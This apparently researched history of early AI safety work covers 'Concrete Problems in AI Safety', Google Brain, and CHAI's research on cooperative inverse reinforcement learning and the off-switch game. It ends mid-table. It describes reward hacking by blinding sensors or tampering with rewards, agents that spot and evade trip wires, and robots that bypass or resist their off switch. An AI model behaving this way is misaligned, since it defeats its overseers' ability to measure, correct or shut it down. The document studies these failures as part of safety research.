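"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going around takes longer. Its designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office also has walls, sockets, laptops and many other things a robot can damage, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers only one thing implicitly gives everything else no value.

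One remedy is to penalise change itself. In its simplest form, the robot would maximise

task reward − λ · d(s_t, s_0),

where s_0 is the state of the office at the start, s_t is its state now, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The flaw is that the penalty covers every change, whoever causes it. A robot trained this way would try to stop the office staff from moving their chairs.

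A better version compares the future that results from the robot's behaviour with the future that would result if it did nothing. Changes made by other people appear in both futures and cancel out. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. Choosing how to measure the distance between the two futures is also difficult. Depending on how the designer describes the room, a spinning fan is either a constant feature or a constant stream of changes.

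Another proposal was to penalise the robot for being in a position to do damage. People might prefer that it never carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no intention of spilling any. Information theory supplies a candidate measure called empowerment:

max I(A; S′),

where A stands for the actions the agent might take, S′ for the state that results, and I for the information, in bits, that each carries about the other. The maximum runs over all the ways of choosing actions. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and one with a key has more. Researchers usually reward agents for empowerment, whereas here the designer would subtract it.

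Amodei and colleagues explained why penalizing empowerment would fail as it stands. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. If someone in the room is writing down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at the maximum, though its effect on the world may be tiny. The penalty could even lead the robot to smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

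### Reward hacking

A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. For the agent, both are valid ways to earn reward, because the reward function is part of how its world works. Amodei and colleagues cited a real case in which an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

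"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that reward hacking has general causes and shouldn't be blamed on careless designers. A cleaning robot sees only part of an office, so its reward has to rely on imperfect observations. A measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions can also stop tracking it once an agent optimizes hard for it, which economists know as Goodhart's law. For example, a robot that cleans well may use a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. And every reward is computed by a physical device, such as a sensor or a chip, which a capable enough agent could tamper with.

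One of their ten or so remedies was to use several rewards at once. The designer could, for example, measure cleanliness in three different ways and pay the robot according to the worst result:

R = min(R₁, R₂, R₃).

To earn a high reward without doing its job, the robot would have to fool all three measures, but one trick may work on all of them. If each measure relies on a camera, for example, the robot can defeat all three by switching off the lights. Capping the reward is even simpler and removes the incentive to take big risks for a huge payoff, but it doesn't stop the robot from shutting its eyes to earn the ordinary maximum.

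"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested trip wires. The designer deliberately leaves a loophole that the agent could exploit but should not, monitors it, and stops the agent if it uses the loophole. This detects reward hacking without preventing it, and Amodei and colleagues noted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and misbehave somewhere less obvious. The "honeypots" that Victoria Krakovna now works on at Google DeepMind apply the same idea to language models.

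### Scalable oversight

Suppose the robot's true goal is an office that its user would be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody will spend that long on every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible or whether the user looks happy. It should throw away a sweet wrapper and put aside a mobile phone. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but Amodei told Baum that nobody would buy such a robot. His own example of a hard case was a concert ticket, which is valuable only until the concert is over.

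The proposed remedy was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a section of the paper that draws heavily on an earlier essay by one of the authors. The agent sees its true reward in only a small share of episodes, but its designers judge it on all of them. A program learns from the scored episodes to predict the reward, and its prediction r̂ stands in wherever the true reward r is missing:

training reward = r if a person has evaluated the episode, and r̂ otherwise.

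The designer can give less weight to uncertain predictions, or let the agent request an evaluation when it would learn most from one. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection quite well, and later that looking for visible dirt works almost as well with even less effort. Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with simple balancing tasks in which the agent sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes, and checking whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. They suggested Atari games as the next step, where an agent might learn to read the score off the screen after only a few direct rewards.

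"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that an agent that learned to predict its true reward from occasional thorough inspections would not sweep dirt under the rug, because doing so breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward. But if the inspections also miss the hidden dirt, the predictor learns to reward hiding it. A learned predictor can also create a new form of reward hacking. It may give absurdly high values to situations unlike any it has seen, and an agent that maximises its output will tend to find them. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind put a version of the learned predictor into practice.

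### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot foresee. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping without pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket. Common exploration methods choose some actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, so they do nothing to avoid disaster. The worst outcome in an Atari game is a lost life, but an agent in the real world may destroy itself or something else, or get trapped.

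In simple cases, engineers write safety rules by hand, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This doesn't work when there are too many possible disasters to list, as there would be for an agent running a power grid. A more general method uses a policy that the designer already trusts and a model that predicts what each action will do. Before the agent tries something new, it checks whether the trusted policy could recover from the predicted result. The helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy could still pull out in time.

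The method depends on an accurate model, but the model is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where exploration takes place. It also requires a trusted policy that works before the agent has learned the task. Asking a person to approve each risky move avoids both difficulties but raises the problem of scalable oversight again, because the agent may make too many moves, or act too quickly, for anyone to judge.

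Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration probably the most studied of the five problems, but researchers had mostly not yet applied the methods to deep neural networks. Safe exploration also conflicts with a condition in work at DeepMind from that same month. Orseau and Armstrong's proof that Q-learning is safe to interrupt requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, but an agent near a live electrical socket must avoid some actions entirely.

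### Distributional shift

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot trained on factory floors, which may use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash the office dog with soap. The greatest danger is that the robot may be confident in its mistakes. Some of the paper's authors had seen speech systems trained only on clear recordings misinterpret noisy ones while reporting high certainty. A system that recognizes unfamiliar conditions can slow down or ask for help instead of carrying on.

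Statisticians have a standard correction for a mismatch between training and use. Let p₀(x) be how often an input x occurred in training, and p*(x) how often it occurs where the system now works. Each training example then counts in proportion to

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x).

Suppose 1% of the floors in the robot's training were carpeted, but half the floors in the office are. Each carpet example gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each hard-floor example gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. Retraining on the weighted examples prepares the robot for the office without new labelled data.

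But with a thousand training examples, only ten involve carpet, and those ten carry half the total weight. One odd carpet could distort what the robot learns. If no training example had a carpet, the method could not help. The method also assumes that the right response to a given input is the same in both places. A stain that needs bleach in a factory may need something gentler in an office, even if it looks identical. Nobody can test this assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so the method may fail without warning, which Amodei and colleagues considered particularly bad for safety.

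"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also called for systems that can estimate their own error rate in a new setting. Such a system can perform badly there as long as it notices, which may be possible even when the new inputs look nothing like the old ones. The paper added that an agent, unlike a passive classifier, can act to reduce its uncertainty, for example by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear.

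### Did the paper leave out the hardest risks?

People who worry mainly about advanced AI object that the makers of a cleaning robot that shuts its eyes can see what went wrong, change the reward and try again. A system far more capable than its overseers might conceal the fault, or do irreversible harm the first time the fault appeared. The paper partly supports this view. Amodei and colleagues wrote that developers can often correct reward hacking in relatively simple systems without much harm, but that it may become more severe in complex agents that act over long periods. They also warned about agents that see through trip wires.

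In the interview Conn published, Amodei replied that the extreme scenarios are largely the same problems in a more powerful system. Side effects or reward hacking in an AI more capable than people, he said, would look much like what Bostrom describes. He was glad that somebody was thinking about those scenarios, and he called his disagreement tactical. He said science had gained a lot from testing an idea, seeing which part fails, and trying again, which researchers could not do with machines that did not exist.

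Amodei developed the argument a year later in a talk, which jefftk (2017) summarised in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. He argued that an intelligent system has to predict its surroundings, act on its predictions, and pursue complex goals. Research had concentrated on prediction and action because the goal is easy to state in problems such as Go or handwriting recognition. If those abilities advanced too far ahead of work on goals, people might reach human-level AI with little practice at specifying complicated ones. Working on goals now would give them that practice. When jefftk asked why companies wouldn't do this anyway, since they also want systems that behave as intended, Amodei answered that companies will tend to underinvest in safety research because it is more useful in the long run than in the short run.

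This is a good argument for starting with current systems, where researchers can find out when they are wrong. It is less convincing for failures that appear only once a system is capable enough to hide them. Testing cannot help correct a fault it never reveals, and a method that works on weak systems may make researchers wrongly confident about strong ones. How much the paper left out therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviour appears in mild forms first, as Amodei assumed it would.

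### Reception in 2016

The paper came out when many AI researchers wanted to avoid the subject of long-term risk. Ariel Conn, who watched that summer's White House symposia on AI, noticed that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then raised control, transparency and bias as soon as they described their own research. Andrew Ng of Baidu had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei and his co-authors avoided this dispute by writing about cleaning robots.

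Amodei told Baum that the response was even more positive than he had expected. He said newspapers presented the authors as serious engineers, without the usual talk of killer robots. In *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016), the trade magazine eWeek linked the paper to DeepMind's work on interruption, which it called a kill switch. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and a prominent critic of long-term worries, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei attributed this to the paper's concreteness. He said sceptics had doubted that anyone could do research on so vague a danger, and the paper described problems that researchers could write papers about.

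People already concerned with AI risk also welcomed the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone, and Open Philanthropy recommended it both as a guide to how tractable the problem was and as a sample of the research it most wanted to fund. Neither was impartial, since Krakovna had given the authors detailed feedback on the paper and Open Philanthropy disclosed that four of the six were its friends and technical advisers. Etzioni's approval is better evidence that the paper reached beyond its own circle, though it is a single remark, and approving of a list of problems takes much less effort than working on them.

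### How the list has aged

Seventeen months later, in DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and his co-authors built runnable tests for four of the five problems, all except scalable oversight, and added four problems that were not on the list. This also met a request in *Concrete Problems* for a suite of small environments where careless agents come to harm.

Amodei's priorities had shifted by July 2017. He told jefftk that, besides work on goals, he wanted to see more on transparency (how a system arrives at its answers) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system fail). The paper had mentioned transparency only in its list of related problems, and had discussed adversarial examples mainly as a way a learned reward could go wrong.

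The harshest criticism of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from a speaker in the founders' conversation who appears to be Olah, one of its co-authors. He said that the list hadn't held up that well and that these were "not really the right problems", but he didn't say what the right problems would have been. He still considered the paper an important moment because it got people at several institutions to agree in public that there was something real to work on.

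The rise of language models explains part of the change. The paper's robot breaks vases because it has no common sense and can learn what people value only from its reward. Several of Anthropic's founders were drawn to language models because a system trained on human writing must pick up much of this unspoken knowledge. That weakens the vase example, although a system that knows people value vases can still break them.

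Most of *Concrete Problems* is about how to give a system the right aims and train it safely. Only a few paragraphs, on trip wires and on isolating an agent from its reward signal, deal with the possibility that training fails. Later researchers have also prepared for that possibility, as in the work on AI control at Google DeepMind.

### Did Google Brain have a safety team?

There is no known record of a named safety team at Google Brain in 2016 or 2017. The evidence suggests that a few people there spent part of their time on safety and a larger number worked on related subjects.

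Dean's review of 2016, *The Google Brain Team* (2017), included "AI Safety and Fairness" as one of nine headings. Under it he described *Concrete Problems* as a collaboration between institutions and mentioned no group at Brain to continue the work. The rest of the passage covered privacy and fairness. Brain researchers had worked on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained system reveals very little about any one person in its training data. They had also shown how to adjust a trained predictor to avoid one formal kind of discrimination, using credit scores as the example. Dean counted privacy as an aspect of safety, unlike Amodei and his co-authors.

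Google's review of the team's work in 2017 no longer had a heading for safety. The first of its two posts covered security and privacy, adversarial examples, and efforts to understand why deep learning works, and the second covered fairness. Brain researchers had produced adversarial examples that worked in the physical world, and had trained networks on adversarial examples at large scale to make the networks more robust. This work bears on whether a system behaves as its makers intend, but it does not show that anyone at Brain had AI safety as their main job.

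What a company blog omits is usually weak evidence, but these reviews were meant to publicize the team's work. Brain would have had good reason to mention a safety team if it had one, as DeepMind did in its review of 2017. AI Impacts' low estimate of Brain's safety staff at the end of 2016 is also consistent with Brain having no such team.

Dean, one of Brain's leaders, said in a public question session on Reddit in August 2016 that he did not worry about an AI apocalypse but did have concerns about "AI safety and policy", according to ACS's *Why AI needs diversity*. The way Brain worked may explain why these concerns did not lead to a safety team. According to Google's page about the group, its members set their own research agendas. This let Amodei and Olah write a paper on safety without anyone assigning it to them, but it also meant that the work depended on their staying.

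Google Brain therefore has only one of the three possible founding dates, that of its first technical safety paper, in June 2016. It made no known hire for safety and had no named safety group. Brain belongs in a comparison with DeepMind, if at all, as a place where people did influential safety research without a safety team.

### Where Amodei and Olah went

Amodei, the paper's first author, had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI by 31 August 2016, when Conn published her interview. He said that he intended to follow the agenda with papers on real systems and to keep collaborating with Google. He also said that a number of people had told him since his move that they wanted to work on safety. In his view, too small a share of researchers had been doing so a year earlier, but the share might be reaching a healthier level.

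Olah appears to have stayed at Brain at least through 2017. He worked on interpretability, as he had since before *Concrete Problems*. According to the 2015 notes, he drew the inner workings of neural networks small enough to picture, and then developed techniques for the larger ones that Google used. He also complained in those notes that researchers had too little incentive to explain their work well. In March 2017, Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and others launched Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. Google's review of that year featured Feature Visualization, a project on what networks detect in images. The forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists it among the results he had a part in. By the time of that post, he had left Google and led a team called Clarity at OpenAI.

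Both men later helped found Anthropic, where Amodei became chief executive. The Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* lists *Concrete Problems* among the projects that Anthropic's early staff had worked on together before joining.

By then, some of them were taking seriously the sort of scenario the paper had set aside. In late 2022 one of Anthropic's founders, apparently Amodei, discussed with Christiano whether developers should at some point stop making models larger until they had solved certain safety problems. A single stopping point seemed odd to them, so they turned to a series of thresholds. At each threshold, a developer would test what its model could do and add protections to match. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy developed from this idea.

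Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023, and the safety team that continued in the combined organisation was DeepMind's.

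## Berkeley: the Center for Human-Compatible AI

UC Berkeley opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre for AI safety with five years of funding, ten weeks after Google Brain's safety paper appeared. Google Brain never built a team around that paper. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is dated 29 August 2016, almost three months before DeepMind's safety group first appeared publicly under that name.

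Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Seven other academics joined him as principal investigators and collaborators: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. In a statement published two days later in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), Russell said the work was at a very early stage. He hoped to find doctoral students and postdocs and train them to continue it.

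### The grant and the forecast

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a major priority earlier that year. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant would cover more than half of the first year's budget but only about a sixth of the eventual annual budget.

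Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years. He had already committed most of this money, or soon would, and did not plan to announce a centre without a large new grant. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, which was months away and uncertain.

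Open Philanthropy chose to fund a university centre because it wanted to build AI safety as a field. It expected the centre to give curious researchers a place to learn about the field and perhaps join it, and to give those already working in it more time for research. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of machine learning. This might also reduce the career risk that had kept DeepMind's first safety hire part-time. Russell's standing was another reason, as Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

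Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

The part of the prediction about reputation probably came true, since it required only one adviser to think well of the center. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, cites the 2017 giving suggestions of Open Philanthropy's staff. It reports the view of Daniel Dewey, a grant investigator there, that there was some evidence CHAI was helping the technical safety field grow. Dewey was on the staff, so he may not strictly count as an adviser, but his view makes a bad reputation among the advisers unlikely.

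It is unclear whether the spending half of the forecast came true, because CHAI's 2018 spending does not seem to be public. The launch grant and the Leverhulme money together averaged about $1.26 million a year, so CHAI would have needed roughly $740,000 a year from other sources to meet the forecast. Open Philanthropy also funded work with CHAI in July 2017 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that assists university researchers.

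### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the agent learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm starts from someone's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function that person is maximising. Russell proposed the idea in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in 2000, long before CHAI was founded.

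The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every outcome were worth zero, for example, any behaviour would be optimal. IRL algorithms therefore need an assumption, such as a starting probability for each possible reward function or a model of how often people make mistakes.

Suppose a robot watches someone walk to a coffee machine. She may want coffee in particular, or she may want any hot drink and be equally happy making tea. The robot starts at even odds. Someone who wanted coffee would always choose the machine, and someone who wanted any hot drink would choose it half the time, so the robot should now put the chance that she wants coffee at two-thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that when every action that is optimal for one goal is also optimal for another, seeing such an action cannot make the robot certain of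 the first goal, even if it assumes that the human never makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in using IRL directly to avoid writing a reward function by hand. The first is that a robot that learned a person's reward function and adopted it would want coffee for itself instead of getting it for the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward. The second is that IRL assumes the human acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, even though this is a slow way to make a cup.

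### A game with a reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, who were Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, replaced the one-way observation of IRL with a game for two players. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human H and a robot R receive exactly the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The game has the following parts:

- a set S of states the world can be in;
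- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ);
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount γ, as in Q-learning.

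At the start, the human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. They try to maximise

expected value of Σ γᵗ · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ).

The robot can get more reward if it finds out θ, and the human shares that reward, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn, even though this formula has no explicit term for teaching or learning.

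Games in which two players hold different private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In their main theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes. The game can be solved by a single coordinator who sees only what both players see, tells the robot what to do, and gives the human an action for each possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker cannot see the whole state. The number of hidden states is |S| · |Θ|, so a game with 100 world states and 10 possible rewards has 1,000. There is also an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief (the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ), so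 the robot can forget the rest of its history.

This is still far from practical, because at each step the coordinator has to choose among all possible lists that give the human an action for each possible reward. With five actions and ten possible rewards, there are 5¹⁰ lists, or almost 9.8 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this exponential search by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. The method also works for some humans who are not perfectly rational. It made larger problems solvable, and in the solutions the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

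The second result in the CIRL paper is that the best way to do a task can be a bad way to teach it. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She can make two items, in any mix, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as expert behaviour concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

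Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ to her, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed choice is worth 51, so she should mix whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would mix only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where some squares were worth more than others. A simulated human steered for the first half of the game, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward settings, with either three or ten features in the reward, the instructive demonstrations led to clearly better results on all three of the team's measures.

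The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment does not show that people teach this way. The theory also assumes that the human and robot can agree on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a human to follow the agreed policy, and left coordination to later work.

The first version of the paper, CHAI's first technical work, dates from 9 June 2016, almost twelve weeks before CHAI launched. It appeared between MIRI's announcement of DeepMind's interruption paper and the release of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Russell said at the launch that the Future of Life Institute had funded the earlier work.

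### The off-switch game

In November 2016 the same four researchers applied this approach to shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), they asked whether an agent's uncertainty about its goal could remove its reason to resist being switched off.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

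Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −15. A rational human allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −15 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

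Waiting is worth 6 because the human removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Here Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, because waiting is at least as good.

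The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.75 and waiting is worth 9.9, so Δ is 0.15. At 100%, Δ is zero and the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting.

Orseau and Armstrong's approach at DeepMind was nearly the opposite. They wanted an agent to learn as though interruptions carried no information about its task. In the off-switch game, the robot lets the human press the switch because the press is evidence that its plan was bad. If the switch went off at random, say from a lightning strike, waiting could never beat the better of the robot's other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regarded the two papers as complementary, since theirs is about when an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

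### If the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with a human who errs more often when less is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, she allows the good action in the example 88% of the time and the bad one about 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.0 instead of 6, which is still far better than 0. But a robot that is 99% sure the action is good would get about 8.7 by waiting for this human and 9.75 by acting at once. It would bypass her.

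For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the trade-off exactly:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's real value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her information, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to U.

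A robot is sometimes right to bypass a human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But the same calculation lets a robot overrule a competent adult if it is too sure of its own judgment or underestimates hers.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem either, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants will defer to the human when it should act, which makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, so building deference into systems may reduce their usefulness more as they take on more complicated decisions.

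*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in a programme linked to MIRI, criticised two convenient assumptions, the bell curve and the formula for human error, as typically unrealistic. It worked out what the robot will do for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This result is more general, but the robot still needs a correct idea of how often and in which situations the human goes wrong.

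### If the robot has the wrong model

The theorem also assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the truth. In May 2017, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley examined this assumption in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the human values, and decides each time whether to obey. If its model is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

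The robot in this study scored each action by a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance, and had to learn the weights. When Milli and colleagues gave it irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than it should have but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When they left out features the human cared about, it obeyed too little and could do worse than blind obedience. In an extreme case, the robot will never follow a particular order, because no set of weights makes the ordered action the best choice. Suppose it scores three actions on two features, as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action never scores higher than both of the others, so if that action is "stop" and the human orders it for a reason outside those two features, the robot will not obey.

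Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders, for example, and checks whether its own method would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. Their preferred method should nearly always have followed the order, so frequent disagreement suggests that the robot's model is missing something. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when the model lacked features and did not reduce performance in the long run when it had them all. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience until then.

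Carey (2017), whose work MIRI supported, argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this was not enough. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the robot considers both equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has mistakenly typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human says. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so it takes an action worth −50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add.

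An off switch doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 otherwise. It is still uncertain about θ, as the off-switch game requires, but it doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. If shutdown is hard-wired, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the button. A large reward for accepting shutdown would make a robot without the fault shut itself down too, and a reward that exactly offsets the loss would leave the robot willing to avoid the button for even a trivial gain.

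Carey also found a case in which the test of the first ten orders fails. A robot may treat two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. It then predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and carries out the bad action every time.

Carey's objection is strong because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they did not foresee. The off-switch theorem is correct, but it offers no protection against such mistakes. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, so he objected to relying on uncertainty as the only safeguard, not to the whole framework.

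Berkeley's next reply, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), treated the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definitive statement of it. A designer writes the reward with particular training situations in mind, so the robot should trust it there and be cautious in situations the designer may not have considered, such as a new type of terrain. This makes the robot less likely to exploit a gap in its reward, but the method relies on a model of how designers choose rewards, and that model could be wrong.

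Later work has mostly accepted Carey's point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites his warning that an agent with badly specified uncertainty can still resist correction. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon found that, for several kinds of imperfectly rational human, the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. That is compatible with Carey's example, where the AI is uncertain but this is not enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI asks for permission because of rewards it has learned, not because of built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

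Founders Pledge overstated CHAI's results when it wrote that CHAI had proved that CIRL leads to provably beneficial systems that necessarily defer to humans. The CIRL paper's theorems are about teaching and computing good policies, and the off-switch paper proves deference only under the conditions that Milli and Carey questioned.

### Was CHAI a deep-learning group?

At first, CHAI focused much less on deep learning than DeepMind's group did. The papers on CIRL, the off-switch game and obedience contain theorems and small simulations, and none involved training a neural network. The rewards in the grid and obedience experiments were simple weighted sums. "The Off-Switch Game" mentions AlphaGo only in the comparison that switching off an advanced AI may be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go.

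The founders' backgrounds were also mixed. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Abbeel helped pioneer deep reinforcement learning for robots and was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Singh Baveja specialised in reinforcement learning. But Russell's research covered much of AI, including probabilistic reasoning and planning, Dragan studied how robots work with people, Griffiths modelled human thinking, and Wellman worked on markets and game theory. They knew machine learning far better than most earlier safety researchers, but training large networks was not their main work.

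CHAI's early work was closer to MIRI's theoretical work than to DeepMind's gridworld experiments, although it began from standard ideas in reinforcement learning and appeared at mainstream machine-learning conferences. CHAI later became more experimental. Open Philanthropy made further grants through BERI, including $705,000 over two years, part of which paid for machine-learning researchers. It then recommended $1,126,160 to give CHAI its own computing cluster.

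### The people CHAI trained

CHAI held its first annual workshop on 5 and 6 May 2017. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Rosie Campbell joined as assistant director that October, and Andrew Critch, who had been on leave from MIRI to help launch the centre, became its first research scientist in March 2018. These hiring dates make it difficult to say when CHAI first met the standard of two people whose main job was safety. The professors had other research, and doctoral students did much of the early work. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had started at Berkeley in 2013 and only later turned towards safety.

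Many of the students have since moved to universities, AI companies or other safety organisations:

| Student | Doctoral study | Later post listed by CHAI |
|---|---|---|
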